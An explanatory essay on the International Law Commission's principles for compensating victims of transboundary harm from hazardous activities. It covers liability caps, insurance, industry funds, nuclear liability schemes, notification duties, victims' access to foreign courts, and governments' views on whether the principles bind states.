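A 2005 agreement on environmental emergencies in Antarctica adds terrorism to the exceptions. Victims who caused or contributed to their own damage may also receive less compensation, or none. But states choose whether to allow these exceptions, and some legal systems are stricter. In its gas leak judgment, the Indian Supreme Court also refused to let operators of hazardous activities plead that the damage was unforeseeable.

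If saboteurs blow up a well-run chemical plant, the operator may owe the victims nothing. Paragraph 5 still seems to cover them, because it applies when the measures in the earlier paragraphs are insufficient for any reason.

### Insurance and other security

Under paragraph 3, states should require operators to maintain insurance, bonds or other financial guarantees, because a company may be liable for far more than it owns.

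The Commission explained that insurers need to know the risk as precisely as possible, including the probable number and type of claims and the cost of accidents that affect other countries. New industries, including frontier AI, have few past claims on which to base these estimates. Premiums rise with the risk, and also when laws adopt strict liability or raise liability caps. The Commission was nevertheless encouraged that insurance for oil spills and other hazardous activities was becoming more available.

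The United Kingdom warned the Commission not to overestimate the supply of environmental insurance and said it could not support a general requirement because it might place an unacceptably heavy burden on industry. The Commission kept the requirement but said that states should have some flexibility because their legal systems and economic conditions differ. European Union law was then closer to the British position. The 2004 directive on environmental liability required member states to encourage a market in financial security but did not require operators to buy it.

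Insurance helps victims most if they can claim from the insurer directly. The Basel and Kiev Protocols allow this, although a state can opt out. The insurer can use any defence available to the operator, so if the law exempts the operator from liability for sabotage, the insurer does not have to pay for it either. Insurance can weaken the operator's incentive to take care, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* notes that nobody has studied this effect at length among operators in international settings.

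### Industry funds and additional money

Under paragraph 4, states should "in appropriate cases" require industry-wide funds at the national level. Such a fund spreads the loss from one company's accident across the companies that run the same risk or benefit from it. The main model is oil shipping, where the shipowner pays up to its cap and then an international fund pays, with contributions that depend on how much oil arrives by sea in the participating countries. The Commission thought that if an industry had too few operators to share a loss, the state might have to tax consumers of the industry's products.

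The oil states later added another fund through a 2003 protocol (reproduced in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, 2004). The fund covers people who could not obtain "full and adequate compensation" because the damage exceeded, or might exceed, the existing limit. It raises the total available from all layers to 750 million SDRs per incident. The protocol aims for more than Principle 4 does, since compensation should be full as well as adequate.

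Under paragraph 5, if liability, security and industry funds leave victims without adequate compensation, the state of origin should see that "additional financial resources are made available". The state can take the money from its own budget or raise it from operators or consumers. The Netherlands welcomed this paragraph as good for victims. It had asked the Commission to avoid saying that the state should "allocate" resources, because they did not all have to come from public funds.

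Principle 7(2) says that treaties on particular hazardous activities should also, as appropriate, include industry funds, state funds or both, for when the operator's money and insurance run out. An international fund can supplement or replace national ones. This would help a small country with only two or three chemical plants, whose own fund would have very few contributors. The Commission expected regional agreements to be more fruitful and durable than others in protecting people and the environment.

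### A chemical accident, layer by layer

Suppose the chemical plant near the border explodes and causes €1,000 million of damage in the neighbouring country. The operator is strictly liable, but the law caps its liability at €400 million. The operator has €250 million of insurance and another €300 million of its own money that victims could reach. A fund financed by chemical companies pays up to €350 million more for each accident.

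The insurer pays its €250 million. The operator then pays €150 million, reaches the cap and keeps the rest of its money. The fund adds €350 million, so victims receive €750 million in total and €250 million of their losses remain uncompensated. If everyone's payment is reduced in the same proportion, a farmer who lost livestock worth €100,000 gets €75,000.

The table shows what happens if the cap is removed or the operator is insolvent, meaning here that it has nothing left for victims. Amounts are in millions of euros.

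| Situation | Insurer | Operator's own money | Industry fund | Total paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, solvent operator | 250 | 150 | 350 | 750 | 250 |
| No cap, solvent operator | 250 | 300 | 350 | 900 | 100 |
| Cap, insolvent operator | 250 | 0 | 350 | 600 | 400 |
| No cap, insolvent operator | 250 | 0 | 350 | 600 | 400 |

Removing the cap gives victims another €150 million, but only because the operator has the money. The operator is now liable for the full €1,000 million and runs out of money after paying €550 million, including its insurance. If the operator is already insolvent, removing the cap makes no difference. Insurance matters more in that case, because without it victims would receive only the fund's €350 million.

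The result also depends on how the law defines the fund's limit. In this example, the limit applies to the fund's own payment, whereas the oil funds' limits apply to the total that victims receive from all layers. If the chemical fund always topped up victims' compensation to a total of €750 million, the operator's insolvency would cost the other chemical companies €150 million more and the victims nothing. Removing the cap would save those companies €150 million without changing what victims receive.

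The State of origin now has to decide whether to do anything about the gap. Paragraph 5 applies only if the compensation is not yet *adequate*. With €750 million paid, the government could argue that compensation covering three-quarters of the loss is not grossly disproportionate to it, and add nothing. That argument would be much harder to make if victims had received only €350 million. If the government accepts that more money is due, it could pay from its budget, charge the chemical companies a special levy or combine the two. Principle 4 does not specify who should settle the question if the neighbouring government disagrees.

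### How nuclear liability works

Nuclear power has the most developed layers of compensation. To encourage private investment, the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped each reactor operator's liability, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The operator must first buy $500 million of insurance for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells these policies, describes this amount in *Insurance* as a lifetime total for the site.

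If the damage exceeds the site's insurance, every reactor operator in the scheme contributes, including those that had no part in the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum contribution at $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15.0 billion. The site's insurance brings the total to $15.5 billion, and a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, about $7.9 million per reactor, could raise it to roughly $16.3 billion.

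The law sets the liability limit at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explained, so the cap changes with the number of reactors and their contributions. In 2018, 102 reactors owed up to $121.3 million each, or about $12.4 billion in total. There are now fewer reactors, but the pool has grown because each owes more. If this is not enough, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says, Congress is committed to determining whether further disaster relief is required, but nobody has fixed in advance how much, if anything, taxpayers would add.

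Many European countries rely more on public money. The Paris Convention governs the operator's liability, and the Brussels Supplementary Convention adds further layers. A 2004 protocol increased the amounts, but it entered into force only on 1 January 2022, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Brussels Supplementary Convention*. The combined scheme now provides at least €1.5 billion:

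- The operator is liable for at least €700 million. In the treaty text published by the UK government (2015), this layer comes from insurance, other financial security or public funds.
- The state where the reactor stands then adds public money until the total reaches €1,200 million. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives its maximum share as €500 million.
- All the member states together contribute the last €300 million, as the Nuclear Energy Agency (2017) explains.

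The state's share shrinks if national law makes the operator liable for more. With an operator limit of €1,000 million, for example, the state would owe at most €200 million.

If a nuclear accident caused a loss of 1,000 million, in dollars or euros, victims would receive the full amount under both schemes, but from different payers. In the United States, the insurer would pay $500 million and the reactor operators would share the rest, at about $5.3 million per reactor. Under the European scheme, with the operator's liability set at the minimum limit, the operator would pay €700 million and its government €300 million.

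If a larger accident caused a loss of 20 billion, as in the earlier dam example, the American layers would cover about 80 per cent of it and the European minimum would cover 7.5 per cent. Some European victims could receive more if national law set a higher liability limit for the operator and the operator had the money. But a guaranteed 7.5 per cent would be very hard to call adequate, even by the Commission's lenient test.

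Both schemes fit the structure of Principle 4. The American scheme relies mainly on the industry fund in paragraph 4, although operators contribute only after an accident. The European scheme commits governments to specific amounts, which is more than paragraph 5 calls for. The negotiators of both schemes also knew which activity they were regulating and who would contribute, an advantage that drafters of a general text cannot have.

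### Do caps defeat adequate compensation?

Critics of liability caps have a strong case on principle. The Commission quoted the environmental law scholars Patricia Birnie and Alan Boyle, who wrote that strict liability comes closer to the polluter-pays principle than liability for negligence does, "but not if limited in amount". Their examples, oil tankers and nuclear installations, come from the industries that provide the Commission's main models.

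In the chemical example, the cap let a solvent company keep €150 million while people across the border went unpaid. It is hard to defend the cap as something given in exchange for strict liability, because the victims would prefer strict liability without a cap. A better defence is that a cap can make an industry insurable, or make it possible to bring companies into a common fund that pays even when one of them is bankrupt. American reactor operators together accept contributions of up to $15.0 billion, which few companies could pay alone.

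A liability cap can prevent adequate compensation, depending on the operator's wealth and the layers of funding above the cap. A low cap backed by a large fund may protect victims better than unlimited liability for an operator with little money. If there is no fund and the operator is rich, a low cap mainly protects the operator's shareholders. The Commission addressed this by advising states to set caps high, but it did not say how high or require a fund wherever there is a cap.

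### Must the state pay, or the operator alone?

Governments read paragraph 5 very differently. In comments collected by the United Nations, the United Kingdom feared that the paragraph might leave states with residual liability, which the UK considered neither existing law nor desirable. But the commentary says that the paragraph does not directly require the state to set up government funds, and that paragraphs 3, 4 and 5 are guidelines to encourage best practices.

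Those who side with victims object that this leaves the last layer of compensation unfunded. A state can accept paragraph 5 and still not know how much it should add, or when. If it adds nothing, the loss falls on the people affected or on their own government. In the 2022 debate, Antigua and Barbuda, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States, called it "inequitable, and frankly unjust" to expect small islands to spend their national budgets responding to harm that others had caused. The Netherlands wanted to put the duty to make compensation available into the prevention articles, which the Commission had meant to become a treaty.

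In 2022, the United Nations reports, Mexico proposed rewording the term "allocation of loss" to place responsibility "strictly" on the exploiter, meaning whoever runs the activity for gain, and then adjusting this in line with civil liability treaties. Pakistan and Uzbekistan had taken a similar view in 2006, when both supported an alternative draft of Principle 4 by Rao. Uzbekistan said it preferred this draft because it put a large share of the liability on the operator instead of the state.

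Mexico's proposal has the merit of keeping the cost with the business that profits from the risk. A government that expects to cover the gap may also be less careful about requiring enough insurance, since the operator's savings on premiums help the country's economy. But if the exploiter alone had to pay in the chemical example, victims would receive €550 million from a solvent company with no cap on its liability, or €250 million from an insolvent one, and bear the rest themselves. If "exploiter" could mean the whole industry, an industry fund would preserve much of what Mexico wants, since the money would still come from companies that run the same risk.

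The International Law Commission answered such demands by saying that a general and residual text did not need to fix each party's share or define the state's role precisely. This is a convincing reason not to choose numbers, since the nuclear operator's €700 million would be far too high for a tannery, and a country with one chemical plant cannot copy a pool of 95 reactors. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the state's role undefined, because the Commission could have asked every state to announce, before licensing an activity, who would pay once the insurance and the industry fund ran out, without prescribing the answer.

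## What must be done after an accident, and where can victims claim?

Principle 5 covers the emergency response to an accident that has caused, or is likely to cause, damage across a border. In comments collected by the United Nations in 2006, the Netherlands said this is not really a matter of allocating loss, because the aim is to avoid further damage. It still welcomed the principle as a link to the prevention articles.

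The principle has five steps, and their wording varies in strength:

1. The State of origin *shall* promptly notify all states affected or likely to be affected, and tell them the possible effects.
2. The State of origin *shall* ensure appropriate response measures, with the appropriate involvement of the operator. It *should* rely on the best available science and technology.
3. The State of origin *should*, as appropriate, consult those states and seek their cooperation.
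4. The affected states *shall* take all feasible measures to reduce the damage and, if possible, eliminate it.
5. All these states *should*, where appropriate, seek help from international organisations and other states, on mutually acceptable terms.

After the explosion at the chemical plant, the government would first ask the operator for the facts. The International Law Commission thought the operator was best placed to say what had happened, when and where, and how people in danger could protect themselves. The government's warning to the neighbouring country should cover the nature of the damage, its likely effects and possible precautions. The government may not have all this information at once, so it would pass on what it has as soon as practicable.

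The response should begin inside the State of origin, if possible before the damage crosses the border, and need not wait for a finding of fault. The operator keeps the primary responsibility for preparing for emergencies and responding to them. If the operator cannot act, the State must arrange the response, and it may recover its reasonable costs afterwards. The Netherlands warned that giving operators a task makes sense only if they are capable of limiting the damage.

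The neighbouring country also has to act, and it could lose compensation if it doesn't. The Commission relied on the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a dam project on the Danube. Slovakia had invoked a general principle that an injured party must limit its own losses. The International Court of Justice observed that, under such a principle, a state that failed to do so could not claim for damage it could have avoided. For example, if a public waterworks ignored a warning and kept drawing from a poisoned river, its owner might be unable to claim for the ruined filters. The Court did not have to apply the principle to the dam dispute, but the Commission still considered its remarks an important recognition of a duty to mitigate.

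### What if the government did not know?

According to the United Nations, Malaysia objected in the Sixth Committee's 2022 debate that Principle 5 was "silent on the element of knowledge". It thought a state should have to respond only when it knows about the incident. Read literally, the principle does seem to apply from the moment the accident happens, even if the operator says nothing about it for a week, as could happen at a chemical plant or with frontier AI.

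The commentary partly answers this by describing notification as an obligation of due diligence, or proper care. A government that could not have found out about the accident has presumably not breached this obligation. The legal scholars Birnie and Boyle, whom the Commission cites, also described a customary duty to warn of "known" environmental hazards. They based it on the *Corfu Channel* case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters.

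But if Malaysia's condition counted only actual knowledge, a government could escape the duty by never requiring operators to report accidents. The Commission expected the State of origin to keep monitoring a hazardous activity after authorising it, so a government that had stopped monitoring could not easily plead ignorance. Barboza's 1989 test, which also counted what a state had the means of knowing, would have met Malaysia's concern without letting governments avoid the duty by failing to monitor.

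### Why "shall" appears in some places

Mexico wanted "shall" instead of "should" throughout Principles 4 to 8, while Matheson opposed any use of "shall". The final text uses it in only a few places. Matheson (2007), in *The Fifty-Eighth Session of the International Law Commission*, lists these as the rule on limits to the operator's liability in Principle 4, parts of Principle 5, the first paragraph of Principle 6 and the non-discrimination rule in Principle 8. He describes each as "the product of hard bargaining behind the scenes".

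In its commentary, the Commission gave no general reason for the choice, but its reasons for some of the steps suggest that it mostly used "shall" where it could point to existing law. For notification, it cited the scholar Phoebe Okowa, who found the duty to warn in judgments of the International Court of Justice and in a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. It was more cautious about consultation because states differ in location, capacity and willingness to cooperate, and it thought "as appropriate" would allow for these differences. Still, "shall" is weak evidence of a customary duty, because the Commission wrote that its wording was not meant to affect the status of any of the principles in customary law.

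Some governments were unhappy with the compromise. The United Nations' *Topical summary of the discussion held in the Sixth Committee* (2007) records that some delegations found Principle 5 too prescriptive for a declaration. It also records a complaint that "appropriate" did not make clear which response measures a state had to take. The United Kingdom had earlier asked whether the Commission meant a legal duty and, if so, whether a state owed it to its own nationals or to other states. The final text names the state that should take each step but does not settle the United Kingdom's question.

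### Equal access to remedies

Under Principle 6(1), states *shall* give their courts and administrative bodies the power to deal with transboundary damage from hazardous activities on their territory or otherwise under their jurisdiction or control. They must also ensure that these bodies have "prompt, adequate and effective remedies" available. Under Principle 6(2), victims abroad *should* have access to remedies no worse than those open to victims of the same incident at home. Principle 8(2) adds that the principles, and any measures a state adopts to implement them, *shall* apply without discrimination based on, for example, nationality, domicile or residence. The commentary confirms that these three grounds are only examples and also rules out discrimination by race, gender, religion or belief.

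Procedural rules can deny foreign claimants equal access to courts. A court may ask them to deposit money for the other side's legal costs, deny them legal aid, or refuse to hear cases about land abroad. The International Law Commission cited scholars who would remove all three obstacles. Its most advanced example of equal access was a 1974 convention between Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Under it, if a Danish factory may harm someone in Sweden, that person can challenge the factory's permit in Denmark, appeal against the decision and claim compensation, all on the same terms as a Dane. The Commission noted that this was possible because the four countries had largely the same environmental standards.

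Equal treatment may do little for foreign victims when countries' standards differ. Suppose the chemical plant's home country limits compensation for a serious lung injury to €20,000, while courts across the border would normally award €100,000. A foreign patient who receives €20,000 has had the same remedy as a local one. The Commission admitted that non-discrimination does not guarantee foreign victims a minimum if nationals have none. Principle 6(1) calls for remedies that are adequate in themselves, but the Commission's test of adequacy is lenient enough that a government could defend quite a low award.

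Some delegations saw the threshold of significant damage as a further inequality, since local victims can usually sue over lesser damage. One member of the International Law Commission replied in 2006 that smaller claims were outside the scope of the text, and that the general rule against discrimination in international law could still apply to them. He suggested saying so in the principles. The final text has no such provision, which is a pity, because it would have burdened governments very little.

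### Choosing a court on the Rhine

Principle 6(3) leaves victims free to seek remedies outside the State of origin, but it does not oblige any other country's courts to hear their claims. A long dispute about salt in the Rhine, which the Commission cites, shows why this matters.

The French company Mines de Potasse d'Alsace discharged waste salt into the Rhine as part of its normal operations. Market gardeners and drinking water companies downstream in the Netherlands depended on the river. The Dutch government was unwilling to bring a claim against France, so in 1974 some of the victims sued the company in the Dutch courts. In 1976, the governments along the river agreed to reduce the pollution, but the agreement came into force only in 1985 and did not last.

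The gardeners first had to establish that a Dutch court could hear a claim against a French company. A European treaty, the Brussels Convention of 1968, allowed claimants to sue where the harmful event occurred, which could mean France or the Netherlands. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled in the gardeners' case that claimants could choose either. They continued their case in the Netherlands, and in 1988 the company settled for about $2 million, just before the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Water companies that claimed in France got nothing, because the court there found no sufficient causal link between the salt and the corrosion they complained of.

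Corroded pipes and damaged crops raise different questions of proof, so these cases don't show that Dutch courts were more generous. The gardeners did have the advantage of suing at home, but they still waited 14 years.

Under the Brussels Convention, victims can sue where they suffered the damage, where the operator has its home or principal place of business, or where the harmful act took place. Gaja, a member of the International Law Commission, had this last option added to the Commission's commentary in August 2006, citing the European Court's interpretation. The Lugano Convention and the Basel and Kiev Protocols offer a similar choice. Victims in countries without such a treaty depend on the local courts' rules.

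Several governments worried about giving victims too much choice of where to sue. The Czech Republic warned of "forum shopping", where claimants pick the court that suits them best, and of several suits over the same damage. It wanted the Commission to include two common rules of procedure, one to stop a second court from hearing a case already pending elsewhere and one to stop anyone from reopening a decided case. The Netherlands preferred a single forum, in the country where the damage was caused. It argued that the oil and nuclear treaties, which it described as providing for exclusive liability, were the only ones of their kind that worked well. It also argued that having several uncoordinated courts draw on the same fund would cause problems.

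The Commission did not include a choice of court or a rule on parallel suits in Principle 6. In the debate of May 2006, Xue pointed out that negotiators at the Hague Conference on Private International Law had needed more than ten years to agree on a treaty about courts and judgments, and that the result differed drastically from their earlier draft. Another member said that the Commission lacked the necessary expertise. Leaving these issues out was probably realistic, but many victims' claims would depend on them.

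### Refusal, applicable law and enforcement

Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, used mainly in common-law countries, a court that has jurisdiction may still decline to hear a claim because a court elsewhere is better suited to it. After the Bhopal disaster, the Indian government consolidated the victims' claims and took them first to the United States, where Union Carbide was based, but the American court dismissed the case on this ground and referred it to the courts of India.

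Principle 6 would not have helped the Bhopal victims sue in America, the parent company's home country. The plant was in India, so India would have been the State of origin and the victims would have been domestic. If the gas had reached a neighbouring country, victims there should have had the same access to Indian courts as Indians, but still no right to sue in America.

Once a court accepts a case, it has to decide which country's law to apply, and this can determine how much the victim receives. Some countries, including Venezuela, Tunisia and several in Europe, apply the law most favourable to the victim. American courts tend to apply the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the event and the parties. During the International Law Commission's debate, Matheson imagined an accident in Mexico that caused heavy damage there and lesser damage in the United States. If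 a Mexican court always had to apply the most favourable law, an American claimant might recover more for pain and suffering than Mexicans hurt in the same accident, and even punitive damages. That outcome would satisfy Principle 6(2), since the foreign victim is no worse off than the domestic ones, but it would be hard to reconcile with Principle 8(2). The Commission noted that practice varied and did not choose between the approaches.

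If the operator has no assets in the country where a victim wins a judgment, a court in another country must recognise the judgment before anyone can seize the operator's property there. The usual grounds for refusing are fraud, an unfair trial, conflict with an earlier decision, and public policy, meaning that the judgment offends basic values of the country asked to enforce it. The American court that declined to hear the Bhopal claims stipulated that Indian judgments could be enforced in the United States. Without such an assurance, victims sent to another court may win a judgment they cannot enforce.

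Suppose a farmer across the border from the chemical plant has lost livestock worth €100,000. Her own courts would award the full amount, but the operator's money is all in the State of origin, whose courts might refuse to recognise the judgment. If she sues in the State of origin instead, she can enforce the judgment directly, but the law there limits her claim to €60,000. She may well be better off with the smaller award, and Principle 6(2) should give her access to that court on equal terms with local victims. The Netherlands asked the Commission to include the recognition of judgments in Principle 6, but the Commission discussed it only in the commentary.

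### Claims procedures and information

Because lawsuits abroad are slow and expensive, Principle 6(4) says that states *may* provide international claims procedures that are quick and involve minimal expenses. The International Law Commission mentioned joint claims commissions, negotiated lump sums, and payments by the state of origin into a procedure that the affected state runs. Victims could also receive provisional payments while their claims were pending. One of the International Law Commission's models was the United Nations Compensation Commission, which, according to Matheson, adopted simplified procedures to help individual claimants.

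A settlement can compensate victims quickly and spare them a trial, but it can also cover very little of their loss. In November 1986, water used to fight a fire at a chemical warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine and caused serious harm downstream in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The parties settled more than 1,000 claims privately for 36 million German marks, and most of the money went to states. After the *Ixtoc I* oil well blew out off Mexico in 1979, the American government settled with the American company that owned the rig. The company paid about $4.1 million in all, which was about 1 per cent of the combined clean-up costs ($12.5 million) and estimated losses to fishing and tourism ($400 million).

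Whether victims have a claim worth bringing may depend on what information they can get. Under Principle 6(5), states *should* guarantee "appropriate" access to information, including information about the nature of the risk, the safety standards that applied and the insurance the operator had to hold. The chemical plant's neighbours could use this to find the right insurer and to help show that the plant's chemicals caused their injuries. But the word "appropriate" also allows a government to refuse access. The Commission expected a government that refuses to give its reasons and explain how to seek a review, but it did not specify which secrets would justify a refusal.

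## Are the principles binding, and who has used them?

The principles are a non-binding declaration. The Commission chose that form because it thought governments would accept the substance more widely, according to the United Nations' *Compilation of decisions of international courts, tribunals and other bodies* (2013). The Commission concentrated on writing a coherent set of standards and did not try to identify which parts were already customary international law.

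That question still matters, because a state must do what the principles recommend if a customary rule already requires the same thing.

### Are any parts customary law?

A rule becomes customary international law when states generally follow it and believe that the law requires them to. A government that pays foreign victims as a favour, as the Soviet Union did after its satellite crashed in Canada, adds to the practice but doesn't show that it believes the law requires payment. A rule can also bind states as a general principle of law, which international courts may derive from rules common to national legal systems.

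Some governments have claimed that the principles meet one of these tests. According to the United Nations record of the Sixth Committee's October 2022 debate, the Alliance of Small Island States said that parts of both the prevention articles and the principles reflected existing customary law. Chile gave a fuller argument, saying that states had written the provisions into their own laws and that this showed they believed they were acting on "a legal imperative". A claim about custom needs both a practice and a belief of this kind, and Chile asserted both. But it did not name any of the laws, and a government can adopt strict liability just because it thinks the policy is good. Later in its statement, Chile described both texts as an example of "progressive development", the United Nations term for proposing new law.

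Iran came closer to arguing from general principles. It said that the two texts contained elements common to international schemes and the civil liability laws of many countries, and were therefore part of existing law. But it added that they were mostly proposals for new law, and referred to the lack of specific treaty or customary rules on liability and the allocation of loss. These statements may be consistent, because many countries may make dangerous businesses pay without owing each other a duty to do so.

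The United States rejected the claim that the principles are customary law. It argued in 2010 that both texts went beyond existing law and practice and were "clearly innovative and aspirational in character", as the United Nations' *On Issue of Transboundary Damage from Hazardous Activities* reports. El Salvador, which wants a convention, said in 2019 that the principles could influence what states do and so give rise to customary norms, which implies that those norms did not yet exist. In the same debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2020), the Nordic countries said that the provisions of the two texts either reflected customary law or were non-binding guidance, but did not say which were which.

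Whether the principles are binding probably varies by provision. Strict liability is arguably a general principle, at least for the most dangerous activities, because many national laws and the treaties on oil, nuclear power and hazardous waste impose it. In 2010, India also supported the premise that the operator should be primarily liable and carry adequate insurance. However, countries disagree about how far strict liability should extend. The United Kingdom objected to a general rule, and Cameroon said in 2022 that the contours of strict liability were still debated.

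A national law on strict liability is also different from an international obligation to have one. The law determines what a chemical company owes the people it injures. Even if every country had such a law, it would not follow that each government had promised the others to keep it. If one government repealed its law, a neighbour that objected would still have to identify an international obligation that the repeal had broken.

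The duty to ensure compensation is harder to establish. The International Law Commission's draft of the preamble to the principles begins by reaffirming two parts of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. One, Pemmaraju notes, concerns the need for national laws on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. But the Rio Declaration is itself non-binding, so it is better evidence of what governments favour than of what they believe they must do. In 2022 no delegate cited a case in which one state had held another responsible for failing to set up a compensation scheme.

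The best evidence that equal access to courts is binding comes from treaties among European countries, such as the Nordic convention of 1974, but a treaty binds only its parties. In 2022, Iran singled out Principle 6 as important, saying it could encourage states to improve their remedies. This suggests that Iran did not think equal access was already compulsory.

The duty to warn other states after an accident has the strongest support as customary law. Scholars had found support for it in judgments of the International Court of Justice before the Commission finished its work. In the 2022 debate, Micronesia listed notification among the customary rules in the prevention articles, and Iran called the principle of notification undisputed. So a government that concealed the explosion at the chemical plant would very likely break international law. A breach would be much harder to show if the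 government had only failed to make the company buy insurance.

### What the Commission asked for, and what the Assembly did

In 2006 the Commission recommended that the General Assembly endorse the principles in a resolution and urge states to take national and international action to implement them. Instead, in resolution 61/36, *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), adopted on 4 December, the Assembly only took note of the text and commended it to governments. In the Assembly's usage, taking note of a document expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Commending the principles was more favorable, but the Assembly was still only asking governments to look at them.

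If the Assembly had urged states to implement the principles, the legal difference would have been small, since a resolution of this kind could not have made them binding. But it might have mattered more in practice, because the Assembly could reasonably have asked states later what they had done.

The UN General Assembly commended the principles again in resolution 62/68 of 2007, together with the prevention articles, and invited governments to comment on the form of the two texts and on how they had applied them. It made similar commendations in resolution 65/28 of 2010. Further resolutions followed in 2013 (68/114), 2016 (71/143) and 2019 (74/189), and the 2016 resolution "commends once again" the principles. In 2022 the Sixth Committee adopted its latest draft without a vote, and the Assembly passed it as resolution 77/106, also without a vote. The wording commits governments to so little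 that their agreement is almost no evidence of whether they support the principles.

The two texts do not have quite the same prospects of becoming a convention. In resolution 77/106, as in earlier ones, the Assembly invited comments on a possible convention "on the basis of the articles" and did not mention one on the principles. This follows the advice of the Commission, which had recommended a convention only for prevention. Portugal has long wanted a single treaty, and in 2022 it mistakenly told the Sixth Committee that the Commission had recommended a convention based on both texts.

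The Assembly is also taking up the subject less often. It had considered the item every three years since 2007, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 74th session*. In 2022 it put the next debate on the provisional agenda of its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, leaving a gap of five years.

Few governments take part even when there is a debate. There were 13 statements in 2010, 11 in 2016, 14 in 2019 and 17 in 2022, although some speakers represented groups of countries. Written comments are rarer. Eight governments had replied to the Assembly's invitation by mid-2010, and the United States replied later. Most of the United Nations' 193 members have therefore not said in these exchanges whether they consider the principles good law, good advice or neither.

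### Where governments stood in 2022

The table sorts the 17 statements from October 2022 into four rough groups by what each delegation wanted to happen next, although several delegations held more than one view.

| What the delegation wanted | Delegations |
|---|---|
| A binding instrument | Egypt, El Salvador, Mexico, Sierra Leone |
| The two texts joined, or given the same form | Chile, the Netherlands, Portugal |
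| Both texts left in their non-binding form | New Zealand (also for Australia and Canada), Türkiye, the United States |
| More discussion, study or redrafting | Algeria, the Alliance of Small Island States, Cameroon, Iran, Malaysia, Micronesia, Russia |

Egypt's position on the principles is slightly uncertain. According to the official record, its delegate proposed a binding convention based on the prevention articles, but according to the United Nations press account of the same speech, he supported one based on both the articles and the principles. In both accounts he called for legal rules on compensation, so he probably did not mean to leave out the subject of the principles.

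Mexico wanted one general treaty covering prevention and compensation. It also raised questions the principles do not answer, such as whether a state must exhaust the remedies in another country's courts before making an international claim, and what happens when there is more than one State of origin. For deep-sea mining, Mexico proposed unlimited liability shared between contractors and their holding companies, so that victims could claim from the holding company if the contractor could not pay. This would go well beyond Principle 4, which lets states cap the operator's liability and does not require them to make a holding company liable for its subsidiary.

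El Salvador acknowledged that the Sixth Committee had not reached enough agreement for a treaty, and suggested that a working group draft a model instrument or a model law. This may be the most practical proposal, because the principles depend mainly on national legislation and a parliament can adopt a model law without waiting for other countries to ratify a treaty. A model law would also have to settle details that the Commission left open, such as the size of the cap.

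The argument for joining the two texts is that preventing accidents and paying for them are parts of the same problem. Chile described them as two sides of the same coin, and wanted a working group to study how states and courts had used the texts before any decision was made on their legal nature. The Netherlands objected to giving the texts different forms. Portugal wanted them to have equal force and enforceability, and said that until a treaty was possible, a single set of articles or principles would be a significant step.

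Combining the prevention articles and the principles in a single treaty has a risk that these delegations did not address. The prevention articles contain rules that many governments already accept as law, but the principles contain much that they do not. A single treaty might raise the status of the compensation rules, but it might equally deter states that would have accepted a treaty on prevention alone.

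The governments that want to keep the texts as they are think a treaty would add little or do harm. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, argued in 2010 that the two texts might be worth more than a convention that failed to attract widespread ratification. The record of the 1990s liability treaties supports this argument. The United States holds that the texts were meant to encourage action in specific contexts, not to become a global treaty. Türkiye said in 2022 that the non-binding form leaves room for practice and law to develop.

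The United Kingdom and China did not speak in 2022 but had stated their views in 2019. The United Kingdom said that nothing had happened since the previous debate to change its mind, and that a convention was "neither necessary nor desirable". China thought the texts were valuable points of reference, but wanted to watch how practice developed and consider a convention only when conditions were right. In 2010 China had also questioned the idea of a State of origin. It thought that identifying this State should take account of the operator's nationality and where the entity controlling the operation is based, as well as where the activity takes place. Under such a test, the home country of a multinational company could share the burden that the Commission placed on the host country.

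Sierra Leone criticised the pattern of postponement. Its delegate said that some governments defer decisions on the Commission's texts to let the texts mature in the courts, which gives judges a task that the United Nations Charter assigns to the Assembly. He warned that such arguments are self-perpetuating and reinforce the Sixth Committee's image as a "graveyard" for the Commission's work. He said that countries meanwhile rely on regional treaties and bilateral arrangements, and the law becomes fragmented.

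He had a point about the delay. In 2010, Austria proposed monitoring state practice and postponing a decision on the form of the principles for six years. When those six years ended in 2016, the Assembly commended the principles again. But supporters of a treaty have not shown that enough governments would join one, and an unratified convention would leave victims no better off than a resolution does.

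### How often have courts used them?

In 2010 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to compile decisions of international courts, tribunals and other bodies that refer to the prevention articles or the principles. Officials searched the case law and asked governments whether they had relied on either text. Only the Netherlands and Qatar sent information. The resulting 2013 report identified five decisions involving the prevention articles: two from the International Court of Justice, two from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and one from the Permanent Court of Arbitration. It found no decisions in which anyone had invoked the principles.

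The count of five is generous, because officials included cases that used the substance of the articles without naming them, and cases that cited earlier drafts. They still found no mention of the principles. One of the five is a dissenting opinion from 1995, six years before the Commission adopted the articles. New Zealand had asked the International Court of Justice to re-examine an earlier case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. Judge Palmer, who thought the Court should do so, proposed weighing the size of the possible harm, its probability, the usefulness of the tests and the cost of avoiding the risk. He found some support for this in the Commission's draft definition of risk, which combined probability and magnitude.

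The best-known of the five is the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, in which Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on a river that forms their border without following treaty procedures. Both sides accepted that Uruguay had to assess the environmental impact first. Uruguay cited the prevention articles to argue that it did not need to assess remote or purely speculative risks. The Court held that general international law may now require an assessment where an industrial project could cause significant harm across a border, but does not specify what the assessment must contain.

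Pemmaraju writes that the Court found Uruguay had failed in its procedural duties to inform and negotiate, but considered a declaration of that failure to be a sufficient remedy because Uruguay had not broken its substantive obligations. The case therefore did not raise the central question of the principles, which is who pays when an accident happens without a breach.

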